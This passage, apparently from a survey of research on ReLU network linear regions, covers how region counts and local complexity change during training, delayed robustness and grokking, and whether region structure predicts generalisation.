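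The random-label counts in the table are evidence against the first half of Hanin and Rolnick's explanation. In every row, the count at epoch 10 is below its starting value, even though random labels contain no general pattern for the network to learn. A weaker version could still be right, in which networks fit coarse features of the data first, whether or not those features generalise. The dip also doesn't occur in every experiment, since Qi and Wei's networks with layers of 32 and 64 neurons already had 42% and 34% more regions after two epochs on the nested rings.

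*Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2026) partly explains why activation patterns change so little in very wide networks. It studies networks with one hidden layer where only the biases are trained. With m neurons, each bias moves by an amount of order 1/√m over a fixed training time, so only neurons that start close to their switching point can change state. As the width grew from 256 to 16,384, the number of neurons that switched for an average training input rose from 32 to 231, but their share fell from 12.5% to 1.4%.

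That result does not explain the dip, because the total number of regions cannot change in a network with one hidden layer. *Regime Change Hypothesis* (2026) describes how and when activation patterns settle in deeper networks as a question that is still open.

### Networks that control movement

In reinforcement learning, a network called a policy chooses actions from the current state, and training adjusts it to earn more reward. One might expect training to concentrate regions along the states a policy often visits, since more regions there would allow finer control. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) tested this on four simulated movement tasks in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained each of 18 policy networks, with 32 to 192 neurons, five times using PPO, a common algorithm.

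One reinforcement learning study joined successive states with straight segments and counted the region boundaries the path crossed. Its main example was HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal. Along a fixed path recorded from the final policy, the number of crossings rose gradually by about 50% during training.

Along the path of the current policy, the number of crossings also rose, but the path grew longer and crossings per unit length fell. The density along paths produced by random actions decreased very slightly. By the end of training, all three kinds of path had densities in the same range, so training had not made regions especially dense around the learned behaviour. On infinite lines through the origin, the count stayed close to one region per neuron throughout.

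The pattern depends on the training method. With another algorithm, SAC, the density started high and dropped rapidly before rising. Networks trained by supervised learning to imitate an expert showed no general increase in density. Cohan and colleagues suggest that the initial weights and the order in which a policy encounters states may both matter. They also caution that most of their tasks involve repetitive movement, although a landing task without it showed a similar gradual increase.

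### Networks trained without labels

*Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, by Muthivhi and van Zyl, compares supervised training with self-supervised training, which uses no labels. Contrastive self-supervised methods train a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image and different outputs for different images. Self-distillation methods train only for the similar outputs. Muthivhi and van Zyl trained each network for 100 epochs and counted its regions on a plane through three images from different classes. FashionMNIST is a dataset of clothing images in the same format as MNIST.

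| Method | Type | MNIST accuracy | MNIST regions | FashionMNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Supervised | 88.0% | 12,817 | 80.1% | 78,178 |
| Triplet loss | Supervised | 85.3% | 7,365 | 82.0% | 41,413 |
| SupCon | Supervised | 85.6% | 11,349 | 80.7% | 40,988 |
| SimCLR | Contrastive | 83.5% | 4,297 | 75.7% | 8,080 |
| MoCo | Contrastive | 66.4% | 8,731 | 70.9% | 35,996 |
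| SimSiam | Self-distillation | 79.2% | 3,653 | 75.2% | 10,731 |
| BYOL | Self-distillation | 67.7% | 3,730 | 76.4% | 20,946 |

The self-supervised networks mostly have fewer regions than the supervised ones, but they are also less accurate, so it is fairer to compare networks at similar accuracy. On MNIST, SupCon had about 7,200 regions when it reached 83.7% accuracy, while SimCLR had 4,297 at 83.5%. On FashionMNIST, however, MoCo had almost as many regions as two of the supervised methods.

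SupCon's region count rose by 137% on MNIST and 63% on FashionMNIST in the first ten epochs, then declined slowly from about the 20th epoch. The self-supervised networks lost regions at first. SimCLR and MoCo then gained regions steadily, while SimSiam and BYOL gained a few and slowly lost them again. Muthivhi and van Zyl are inconsistent about whether the supervised networks' counts also dipped slightly at first.

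Muthivhi and van Zyl also measured the size and shape of the regions. The mean area adds little information to the count, because multiplying the two gives a similar total for every method on the same dataset. The average region has about 3.5 sides for every method, below the limit of four that Gaines and Bi derived for two inputs. To measure elongation, Muthivhi and van Zyl compared the width and height of the smallest upright rectangle around each region. The averages differ little between methods, and the measure can miss a long, thin region that runs diagonally, because its rectangle may be nearly square.

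The count was most informative when training went wrong. Self-distillation can collapse, meaning the network gives nearly the same output for every image. Muthivhi and van Zyl provoked this by removing the part of SimSiam that normally helps prevent it. By about step 150, the network had only 5% of its initial regions. The spread of its outputs, a standard warning sign, did not begin its gradual decline until about step 400.

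### From slices to the full input space

A modest change in the number of regions on a slice can correspond to a much larger change in the full input space. HalfCheetah's state has 17 coordinates, and the density of boundaries rose by 50% along the final policy's path. If it rose by that much in every direction, the number of regions per unit of volume would rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁷, or about 1,000. Cohan and colleagues did not measure whether it did.

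Counts on infinite lines and planes hardly change when all the boundaries move closer to the data or further away, as happens when the biases are rescaled. They therefore cannot show whether the area around the data became simpler.

An average over many lines can also hide differences between them. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) derives a formula for how often neurons switch along segments between data points. The formula is accurate for newly initialised networks. How training changes the switching frequency depends strongly on whether a segment joins two inputs of the same class, joins inputs of different classes, or leaves the area where the data lie.

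Most of the networks in these experiments have at most a few hundred hidden neurons, and most of the runs are short. Hanin and Rolnick's main MNIST experiments last 20 epochs, and the self-supervised runs last 100. The number of regions can keep changing for much longer. With 200 random points, Qi and colleagues' network gained another 650 regions between epochs 1,000 and 50,000. Other researchers have found that regions move away from the data and towards the decision boundary late in training.

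## What happens to the regions around the data late in training?

When training continues long after a network has fitted its data, region boundaries often become sparser around the data and accumulate near the decision boundary. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) calls this region migration. The paper argues that it explains both grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data, and a similarly late gain in resistance to adversarial attacks. Later experiments confirm that boundary density around the data can fall late in training, but the cause is disputed because a different optimiser or higher numerical precision can prevent the fall.

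### Late gains in accuracy and robustness

Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in a small transformer that learned addition modulo 97. The network trained on half of the 9,409 possible sums and soon answered all of that half correctly, but its accuracy on the other half rose only much later. In *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025), De Mello Koch and Ghosh report that the training error for division modulo 96 almost vanished after about 5,000 steps (updates of the weights), but the network generalised only at around 100,000.

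Image classifiers usually show no such delay on ordinary test images, so Humayun and colleagues looked at adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. They generated these with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the pixels step by step in the direction that increases the network's loss, while keeping each pixel within ε of its original value.

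Humayun and colleagues trained their main MNIST network, which had four layers of width 200, on 1,000 images for 100,000 steps, or 20,000 passes through the data. Its accuracy under attack began to rise after about 10,000 steps, long after test accuracy had levelled off. They call this late rise delayed robustness. They also found it in ResNet18, a convolutional network with skip connections, trained on CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy under attack also began to rise after about 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps it almost equalled the accuracy on unaltered images.

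### Counting boundaries with a small frame

To follow the regions during these runs, Humayun and colleagues estimate the density of region boundaries around a data point, which they call local complexity. For an input x, the procedure is:

1. Choose P random directions at right angles to each other, and mark the two points at distance r from x along each direction. These 2P points are the corners of a cross-shaped frame.
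2. Compute every first-layer neuron's weighted sum z at all the corners. Count the neuron if z is positive at some corners and negative at others.
3. Pass the corners through the first layer, and treat the results as the corners of a frame in the second layer's input space.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each later layer, and add up the counts.

They usually set P = 25 and r = 0.005, and average the result over 1,000 or more points.

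The count is exact in the first layer, because a flat boundary cuts through the frame only if it separates some of the corners. In later layers, the count can miss boundaries. In the tent network, for example, a frame centred at x = 1/2 with corners at 0 and 1 misses the second layer's breakpoints at 1/4 and 3/4, because the tent function is zero at both corners. Smaller frames make such errors rarer. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10, Humayun and colleagues found that the layers distorted the frame only slightly when r was at most 0.014. For a three-layer MNIST network, they also compared the estimates with exact region counts from SplineCam in the neighbourhoods of 500 training images, at 20 stages of training. Both showed the same pattern over time.

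Because the procedure counts neurons, it gives only a rough idea of the number of regions. If k flat boundaries cross a neighbourhood, they divide it into at least k + 1 and at most 2^k regions. A count of 25 could therefore mean anywhere from 26 to over 33 million regions.

The frame also covers a tiny neighbourhood. In a space of 784 pixels, a random direction runs almost parallel to any given boundary, so with the usual settings the frame typically detects a first-layer boundary only if it passes within about 0.0004 of the image. An attack with ε = 0.06 can move the image by up to 0.06 × √784 = 1.68, more than 4,000 times as far. A low count is therefore weak evidence of how many regions the attack can reach. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) adds that users must tune the estimator's settings for each architecture, which makes it hard to compare values between networks.

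### Fall, rise and second fall

In Humayun and colleagues' experiments, local complexity around the data typically fell at first, rose until the network had fitted its training data, and then fell again. The first two phases resemble the dip and rebound that Hanin and Rolnick found when they counted regions on lines and planes. Accuracy under adversarial attack rose during the second fall. The first fall was absent in some cases, such as when the initial weights were eight times their usual size.

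During the second fall, boundaries also became sparser around randomly chosen points. To find where the boundaries had moved, Humayun and colleagues used SplineCam to draw the exact regions on planes through three training images. Late in training, the images lay in large regions and the boundaries were concentrated around the decision boundary. In one network at step 95,381, two squares near the decision boundary contained 88,362 and 123,156 regions, while two squares of the same area further away contained 32,018 and 33,273.

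Neurons in deeper layers, whose boundaries can bend around the data, contributed most to this pattern.

The second fall in local complexity came earlier with wider and deeper networks, larger batches and more training data. Random labels delayed it, and more randomly labelled images delayed it further. Because the fall still happened with random labels, which give the network nothing to generalise, a fall in local complexity cannot be enough to produce grokking on test data.

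Batch normalisation had the strongest effect. It subtracts from each neuron's weighted sum its average over the current batch of training examples, then divides by the standard deviation. Before any learned shift, the neuron therefore switches at the batch average. This boundary has a smaller mean squared distance to the batch than any parallel hyperplane, so normalisation keeps boundaries close to the data. When Humayun and colleagues added it to a convolutional network on CIFAR10, local complexity was higher, the first fall disappeared and the network showed no delayed robustness. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation on the much larger ImageNet dataset, local complexity kept rising throughout training.

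### Boundary density with noisy biases

In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar define local complexity in a way that allows proofs. They keep the weights fixed and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every bias. The local complexity is then the expected amount of boundary per unit of volume around a data point, averaged over the data. (In the plane, the amount of boundary is its length.) They show that it equals

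LC = Σᵢ E[ ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ × ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)) × 1ᵢ(x) ].

The sum runs over all neurons, and neuron i switches on when its weighted sum zᵢ exceeds its bias. The formula extends Hanin and Rolnick's count of crossings on a line to any number of inputs. As before, ρᵢ is the probability density of the bias, and the factor 1ᵢ(x) leaves out neurons that cannot affect the output at x.

Local complexity can fall because gradients shrink, even if no boundary moves. For example, a single neuron max(0, wx) whose bias has mean zero has its breakpoint at x = 0 for any positive w. If the bias has standard deviation σ = 0.05, the local complexity at x = 0 is about 8 when w = 1 and about 4 when w = 1/2. Doubling the neuron's output weight when w is halved keeps the function the same, but the local complexity still halves. The frame estimator avoids this problem because it uses only the sign of the weighted sum with its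 actual bias.

Patel and Montúfar prove three kinds of results about their measure.

**Low-dimensional features.** Around a given input, a layer may respond to changes in only a few independent directions. The number of directions is the rank of the matrix whose rows are the neurons' gradients, and the layer's local rank is the average of this number over the data. If a layer has n neurons, rank k and largest singular value s (the most it stretches any direction), its gradient lengths add up to at most s√(nk). A low local rank therefore limits local complexity, provided s stays bounded. (The published inequality uses the number of inputs instead of n, which fails for a wide layer of identical neurons with one input, but the argument works with n.) Conversely, low local complexity limits the number of directions in which a layer responds strongly.

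In a four-layer network trained on synthetic Gaussian data, the correlation between local complexity and local rank was 0.85 in the second layer, 0.96 in the third and 0.99 in the fourth. On MNIST, local rank dropped at about the same time as local complexity fell for the second time and robustness rose.

**Total variation.** This is the average length of the output's gradient over the data. Apart from small error terms, it satisfies

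TV × (L × c / C) ≤ LC,

where L is the number of layers, c depends on the noise, and C is the greatest steepness of the part of the network that follows any given layer. Low local complexity therefore makes the output nearly flat around typical data points, as long as the later layers are not too steep. For a function of a single input, Patel and Montúfar also prove that a sufficiently low total variation rules out adversarial examples near a point that the network classifies with a clear margin. The output would have to fall by more than the margin to change the class, and the low total variation leaves no room for such a fall where data are dense.

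Their experiments only partly support this explanation of robustness. They trained a network like the one Humayun and colleagues used on 1,000 MNIST images. With initial weights at twice the He scale, local complexity and total variation both fell as robustness increased. At the standard scale, local complexity still fell and robustness still rose, but total variation sometimes increased. The inequality can still hold then, because the later layers had become steeper and C had grown.

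**Weight decay** shrinks the weights slightly at every step, which limits the neurons' gradients and therefore local complexity. If the weights grow late in training in the way Lyu and colleagues' theory of grokking predicts, local complexity is at most proportional to log(1/λ), where λ is the strength of the decay. Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 would halve this bound. In networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, the final local complexity roughly followed the prediction, with an R² of 0.70, and local complexity fell earlier when the decay was stronger. Humayun and colleagues' evidence is less clear. Their summary table lists weight decay as delaying the gain in robustness, but their text says the effect can be in either direction.

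### Unstable training and weak attacks

*Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog, 2026) reproduced the MNIST result and traced it to two side effects of very long training.

The first comes from Adam, the optimiser that Humayun and colleagues used. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size, plus a small constant δ. After the network has fitted its data, gradients stay tiny for many steps, and this division can make the updates far too large. With the usual learning rate of 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁸, Adam can multiply a gradient by up to 100,000. Raising δ to 10⁻⁴ limits the factor to 10. A variant called AMSGrad divides by the largest estimate so far, which also prevents the problem.

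Van den Beemt and colleagues trained the same network for ten million steps with a squared-error loss. With standard Adam, the loss became unstable at about the same time as local complexity around the training images began to fall. More and more neurons then died, meaning they were off for every training image. Accuracy under PGD rose, but ordinary accuracy fell. With AMSGrad, local complexity rose smoothly and levelled off, few further neurons died, and delayed robustness did not appear. The larger δ also prevented delayed robustness.

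The second side effect occurs with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It depends on a sum in which the highest-scoring class contributes 1 and every other class contributes an exponentially small term. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct class leads by more than about 17, the other terms are too small to change the computed sum, and the loss becomes exactly zero. At larger leads, the small terms themselves round to zero. PGD uses the gradient of this loss, so it can fail even when adversarial examples exist. With 64-bit arithmetic, local complexity on MNIST stayed stable for a million steps and delayed robustness did not appear.

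Stronger attacks also found many adversarial examples that PGD had missed. Van den Beemt and colleagues used an enhanced version of AutoAttack, which combines several methods, and a version of PGD that rescales the class scores to avoid rounding errors. At ε = 0.06, ResNet18 had practically no robustness to these attacks on CIFAR10. On MNIST, the networks whose loss had become unstable remained somewhat robust. Van den Beemt and colleagues suggest that even these attacks may have missed some examples, or that the instability may have left a simpler and slightly more robust network. They propose checking this with formal verification.

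Their account gives another reason why batch normalisation removes delayed robustness. In a network with skip connections, normalisation stops the class scores from growing so large that the loss rounds to zero, so PGD keeps working.

### Evidence for a real gain in robustness

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found late gains in robustness that persisted under AutoAttack. Their attacks allowed smaller changes to the input, with ε = 0.03 on MNIST and 0.0025 for ResNet18 on CIFAR10. The second value is 24 times smaller than van den Beemt and colleagues' 0.06. The two results are compatible because a network late in training may withstand tiny changes but still misclassify inputs after larger ones. Fahradyan and colleagues also trained with Adam, so their results do not rule out unstable updates as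 the trigger.

One explanation links the fall in local complexity to massive activations, a handful of values inside a network that grow far larger than the rest. A neuron with weights w, bias b and layer input h switches on or off at a distance of |w·h + b| / ‖w‖ from h. If one entry of h is enormous and has a substantial weight, this distance is large, and small changes to the input no longer switch the neuron. Skip connections carry the large entry to later layers, where it has the same effect.

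To test this, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest activations of trained networks to zero and compared the result with that of zeroing the same number of activations chosen at random. Consistency is the share of predictions that an attack leaves unchanged.

| Network | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny (images) | None | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
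| ViT Tiny (images) | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| ViT Tiny (images) | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| Small GPT (text) | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| Small GPT (text) | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| Small GPT (text) | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M (text) | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| Pythia 160M (text) | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| Pythia 160M (text) | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

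Removing the largest activations brought boundaries back towards the data in all three networks, which is good evidence that large activations keep local complexity low. The evidence about robustness is weaker, because removing them also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy, and a damaged network may be easier to fool for other reasons. Language models tend to use smooth activation functions, which have no exact linear regions, so for these models the estimator counts only the neurons whose weighted sums change sign.

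During the training of Pythia 1.4B, a larger language model, local complexity fell as massive activations grew and the model became more resistant to small changes in the word embeddings. Transformers like Pythia use layer normalisation, which, unlike batch normalisation, did not prevent this late gain in resistance.

### Does region migration cause the gains?

Each of these interventions changes more than the region boundaries. Replacing Adam with AMSGrad also stabilises the loss and keeps neurons alive, and zeroing activations also lowers accuracy. The experiments therefore cannot isolate the effect of the boundaries.

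Large regions around the data do not guarantee robustness, because a region boundary marks a bend in the function and need not be near a change of class. Let f be a two-class score that changes sign at the decision boundary. If the region around x is large enough, the nearest decision boundary is at distance |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖. With a score of 1 and a gradient of length 10, an attacker can reach the decision boundary by moving the image only 0.1, however large the region. With the same score and many small regions whose gradients are all shorter than 0.1, the attacker has to move it more than 10. Large regions help only if the gradient is also small relative to |f(x)|. Some training methods therefore push both region boundaries and the decision boundary away from the data.

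*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful control experiment for grokking. Tian and colleagues repeated the addition task modulo 97 with the same network, optimiser and number of training examples, but always placed a + b and b + a on the same side of the split between training and validation data. Validation accuracy remained low in all ten runs, although the training loss still showed the sudden spikes that earlier work had associated with grokking. They did not measure local complexity. Doing so would show whether it falls in this task even when the network never generalises.

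### Stable totals and falling local density

The late fall in local complexity is consistent with the nearly constant region counts that Hanin and Rolnick found along lines and planes. Suppose a function of one variable has 100 breakpoints spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the data lie near −0.5 and 0.5. About ten breakpoints are within 0.1 of each data cluster. If training moves all 100 into the interval from −0.1 to 0.1, none remain near the data, but the function still has 101 pieces.

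Networks with one hidden layer provide a stricter test, because their total number of regions is the same for almost all weights. Patel and Montúfar still observed a late fall in local complexity in these networks. Their measure also falls when gradients shrink, so the fall may not be entirely due to boundaries moving away from the data.

The experiments also cover different stages of training. In Humayun and colleagues' MNIST network, the second fall began after about 2,000 passes through a small training set, whereas Hanin and Rolnick's main runs lasted 20 passes. A total number of regions that is stable over 20 passes could still change later, especially if many neurons die in the deeper layers.

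De Mello Koch and Ghosh state that local complexity summed over the whole input space decreases during training. They cite earlier work for this and measured accuracy and mutual information in their own experiments. Humayun and colleagues found a decrease at random points, but this is weak evidence that the total falls, because random points can miss the narrow zone around the decision boundary where regions accumulate. Counting regions on the same long lines before and after the second fall would be a more direct test.

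## Does region structure predict how well a network generalises?

The total number of regions is a poor predictor of how well a network generalises to examples it has not seen. The usual measure of generalisation is the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on new data and its error on the training data. Huchette and colleagues note a common view in machine learning that, of two models that fit the training data equally well, the simpler one is less likely to overfit. If the number of regions measures complexity, fewer regions should then mean a smaller gap.

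A low region count might guarantee a small generalisation gap, or, more weakly, counts might only correlate with the gap across trained networks. The position and shape of the regions might also matter more than their number. A guarantee does exist for some regression problems, but it depends only on the number of regions that contain training data, together with other quantities. Across networks of different sizes, counts correlate poorly with the gap.

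### Worst-case guarantees

A low region count does not by itself guarantee good generalisation, because even a network with a single region can overfit. An affine function of 784 pixels has 785 parameters, so it can match any labels on 785 images in general position. If those labels are random, fitting them gives zero training error but does not help the network predict the labels of new images.

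Classical learning theory considers every function an architecture can compute. The VC dimension of a two-class classifier is the largest n for which varying the weights can produce all 2^n possible labellings of some set of n inputs. If the VC dimension is much smaller than the number of training examples, the gap between training and test error is probably small, whichever weights training finds.

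With one input, the maximum number of regions limits the VC dimension. Each linear piece crosses zero at most once, so a function with R pieces changes sign at most R times. Alternating labels on R + 2 points would require R + 1 changes, so the VC dimension is at most R + 1. For ten layers of two neurons, R is at most 3¹⁰, so the bound is 59,050, which is weak for a network with only 61 weights and biases.

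Better bounds come from fixing the inputs and counting regions in the space of possible weights. A linear classifier with two inputs has three parameters, w₁, w₂ and b. Each data point x defines a plane w·x + b = 0 in parameter space, and crossing that plane changes the point's class. The planes for three points in general position divide the space into eight cells, one for each labelling. Four points give at most 14 cells, fewer than the 16 possible labellings, so the VC dimension is three.

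In a ReLU network, each pair of a neuron and a data point adds a boundary in parameter space where the neuron switches on or off for that point. These boundaries divide parameter space into cells. Within each cell, all the on/off states are fixed and the outputs are polynomials in the parameters, so bounding the number of cells layer by layer also bounds the number of ways the network can label the data points. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues used an argument of this kind in 2019 to show that a network with W parameters and L layers has a VC dimension of at most order W × L × log W. Some networks come close to this bound.

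For large networks, the bound is too high to be useful. A digit classifier with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons has about 2.9 million weights and biases, nearly 50 times the number of training images in MNIST. At that size, the bound allows any gap between training and test error. Yet Zhang and Wu (2020) trained such networks to about 98% test accuracy in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*. The bound is so high because it is a worst-case bound, which must hold for every setting of the weights, including those that memorise random labels.

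### Counting only the regions that contain data

Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, derive a generalisation bound that depends on the trained network instead. They study regression in which each label is a true value plus random noise. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared parameters. The bound applies to the gap between the training error and the error on fresh noisy labels for the same inputs.

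The proof asks how much the predictions would change if one label were drawn again and the network retrained. If they hardly change, the network has not fitted much of the noise in that label. The size of the change depends on the effective dimension D, which roughly counts the independent directions in which noise can move the predictions. For a model that is linear in its parameters,

D = Σⱼ (μⱼ / (μⱼ + λ))².

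The numbers μⱼ are the eigenvalues of the matrix formed by taking the outer product of each prediction's parameter gradient with itself and averaging over the predictions. A direction adds nearly 1 to D when μⱼ is much larger than λ, and almost nothing when it is much smaller. Networks need a further correction for the curvature of the loss.

With normally distributed noise of variance σ² and n examples, the expected gap is at most

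√(8RDσ²/n) + 2Dσ²/n,

where R is the expected training loss (half the mean squared error) and D now stands for its expected value. If σ² = 1, R = 0.5 and n = 10,000, a D of 100 limits the gap to 0.22. For comparison, noise alone adds 0.5 to the loss on fresh labels. If D is 10,000, the bound is 4 and says very little.

Activation regions enter because, inside one region, the gradient with respect to the parameters is an affine function of the input. Nearby inputs in the same region therefore have similar gradients, and a few representative gradients can approximate all of them. If the data lie on a surface of dimension m and occupy M different activation patterns, then

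D ≤ (1/γ²) × [M + C × A^(2/(m+2)) × λ^(−m/(m+2))].

Here C depends only on m, and A depends on the surface and on how fast the gradients change within each occupied region. The factor γ reflects the curvature correction and equals 1 for a linear model. Regions without training data do not appear. The result covers networks of any depth, with or without biases.

The bound on the gap shrinks to zero only if the whole right-hand side grows more slowly than n, so a small M is not enough. The affine function that memorises 785 images has M = 1, but it can memorise them only if its penalty λ is very small, which makes the second term large. If every training example has its own region, M equals n and the bound is useless.

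In one experiment, Kharel and colleagues trained a network with 51,712 parameters on 2,048 points from a four-dimensional surface. The points occupied far fewer patterns than the network had parameters, but this was guaranteed, because 2,048 points can occupy at most 2,048 patterns. The bound depends instead on how M compares with n.

Their evidence for the effective dimension is more direct. On a similar task with 4,096 points, training reduced the linear version of the effective dimension from a median of 12.6 to 3.52. Estimates of the gap based on the effective dimension closely followed the observed gaps, but they used the gradients, not the number of regions.

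The theorem applies only to squared error and to new labels for old inputs, whereas the usual test of an image classifier is its accuracy on new images. Kharel and colleagues describe controlling M without strong assumptions as a major open problem, so for now researchers have to measure M after training.

### Comparing thousands of networks

Even without a guarantee, counts could be useful for choosing between trained networks. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) ran the largest test, in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*. They trained fully connected networks with many combinations of width, depth, activation function, optimiser and other settings, and compared only those that fitted their training data. This left 2,160 networks with 100% training accuracy on CIFAR10, and 2,097 with at least 99.9% on CIFAR100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

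To stay close to realistic images, they shifted each test image sideways in steps and joined the shifted copies into a closed path. They then counted transitions, the times a neuron switched on or off along the path, to measure how often the network's linear function changes. They also used the Jacobian norm, which measures how strongly the predicted class probabilities respond to small pixel changes within a region.

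The Jacobian norm correlated with the generalisation gap on every dataset, but the number of transitions generally did not. Novak and colleagues attribute this to network size, since networks with more neurons have more transitions. Larger networks also often generalised better, and the best CIFAR10 network had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that fitted the training data.

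Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one setting. Networks trained on true labels had smaller generalisation gaps than those trained on random labels, and they generally had fewer transitions. The same was true of networks trained with extra shifted images, and of ReLU networks compared with networks whose activation function levels off at both ends. Training on small batches of examples, rather than the full training set at each step, also gave smaller gaps, but the number of transitions did not reflect this. Transition counts near the data therefore carry some information about generalisation when the architecture is fixed.

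Serra and colleagues found the opposite relationship when they compared the exact region counts of their 22-neuron MNIST classifiers with error. Among networks with at least four neurons in each of the two hidden layers, those with more regions tended to be more accurate on both training and test images. A network with only one or two neurons in a layer could have many regions and still perform badly, because so little information passes through that layer.

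These results are compatible. Networks with 22 neurons have difficulty fitting MNIST, so extra regions probably help them fit the training data, whereas Novak and colleagues' networks had already fitted theirs. Serra and colleagues' comparison also uses the error itself, not the generalisation gap.

### Double descent

As networks grow, their test error sometimes falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The peak usually occurs near the size at which the network can just fit all its training data. Double descent is a useful test for region counts because, beyond the peak, test error falls as networks gain neurons.

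Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, using ResNet18 on CIFAR10 with 20% of the training labels replaced by wrong ones. They varied the network's base width, which sets the number of filters in every layer, and trained three networks at each width. Test error fell up to a width of 4, rose to a peak at 16 and then fell again up to 64. The density of regions near the data rose throughout, so it was a misleading indicator of test error during the second fall.

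One study measured the density of linear regions along 1,024 closed paths, each joining a training image to slightly shifted copies of itself, using an algorithm that jumps from one region boundary to the next. It also measured the absolute deviation along these paths, which is the area between the network's output and a straight line joining its values at the two ends of each segment. A function with one sharp bend can deviate more from that line than a function with many tiny bends. Both the deviation and the test error peaked at width 16 and then fell.

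Gamba and colleagues also compared networks of the same size trained in different ways. For each pair of training methods, the table shows the share of paths on which the network trained with the first method had the higher value. The first method should produce the more nonlinear function in every row, so this share would be close to 100% for a good measure of nonlinearity.

| Comparison on CIFAR10 | VGG8, deviation | VGG8, density | ResNet18, deviation | ResNet18, density |
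|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% noisy labels vs. clean labels | 100% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 100% noisy labels vs. clean labels | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| No shifted or altered images vs. with them | 98% | 66% | 100% | 3% |
| After training vs. before | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |

Noisy labels lowered the density on nearly every path in VGG8, an eight-layer convolutional network without skip connections, but raised it on most paths in ResNet18. Within a single trained network, paths with more regions were hardly more likely to have a high deviation. The rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.15 for VGG8 with clean labels to 0.27 for ResNet18 with completely noisy labels, where 1 would mean that both ranked the paths identically.

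The deviation has its own weakness, since multiplying a network's output by ten also multiplies the deviation by ten without changing any region or predicted class. Gamba and colleagues present the deviation as a check on density, not as a new predictor of generalisation.

### Different regions, similar accuracy

The shape of the regions might predict generalisation better than their number does. Zhang and Wu compared MNIST networks with three layers of 1,024 neurons, all trained with the Adam optimiser. They trained some with batch normalisation and others with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, and ran each method at two learning rates.

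An activation region of such a network is the solution set of 3,072 inequalities from the neurons and 1,568 from the limits on pixel values. Its volume is impractical to compute, but convex optimisation can find the largest ball that fits inside it. Batch normalisation produced the smallest balls and made the regions' boundaries closer to perpendicular to one another. Dropout made these boundaries more nearly parallel and produced especially narrow regions near the boundaries between classes.

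Zhang and Wu also took the regions around 1,000 test images and counted how many different classes the network assigned somewhere within each region.

| Training method | Learning rate | Test accuracy | Average classes per region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.001 | 97.8% | 1.116 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.001 | 97.9% | 1.083 |
| Dropout | 0.001 | 97.5% | 1.012 |
| Standard | 0.0001 | 98.0% | 8.766 |
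| Batch normalisation | 0.0001 | 98.3% | 2.622 |
| Dropout | 0.0001 | 98.2% | 1.048 |

At the lower learning rate, a typical region contained almost all ten classes in the standard network and one in the dropout network. The two networks' test accuracies differed by only 0.2 percentage points. The standard network's result contradicts Hanin and Rolnick's conjecture that a network is unlikely to classify two points in the same region differently.

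This is evidence against using region shape to predict accuracy, just as the earlier results are against using the count. One likely reason is that the regions extend far beyond realistic images. In the standard network at the lower learning rate, the points representing other classes lay up to 24 units from the test image on average, in a space whose opposite corners are 56 units apart. The network's behaviour that far from any digit has little effect on its test accuracy.

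### Pieces of the decision boundary

A classifier's accuracy depends only on where its decision boundary lies. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (Piwek, Klukowski and Hu, 2023) therefore counts the flat pieces of this boundary and ignores regions that the boundary does not cross.

The number of linear regions can change without changing the number of linear pieces in the decision boundary. The function |x| + |y| − 1 has four linear regions, and its decision boundary is a diamond with four sides. Adding max(0, |x| + |y| − 2) changes the function only outside a larger diamond, so the new function has eight regions but the same decision boundary.

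Piwek and colleagues count the pieces of the decision boundary by writing the network's output as a difference of two convex functions, each the maximum of finitely many affine functions. The boundary lies where the two maxima are equal, so each piece corresponds to one affine function from each maximum. The algorithm represents each affine function as a point whose coordinates are the function's coefficients, and uses the convex hulls of these points to find the pairs that correspond to pieces. Earlier methods gave only upper bounds on the number of pieces.

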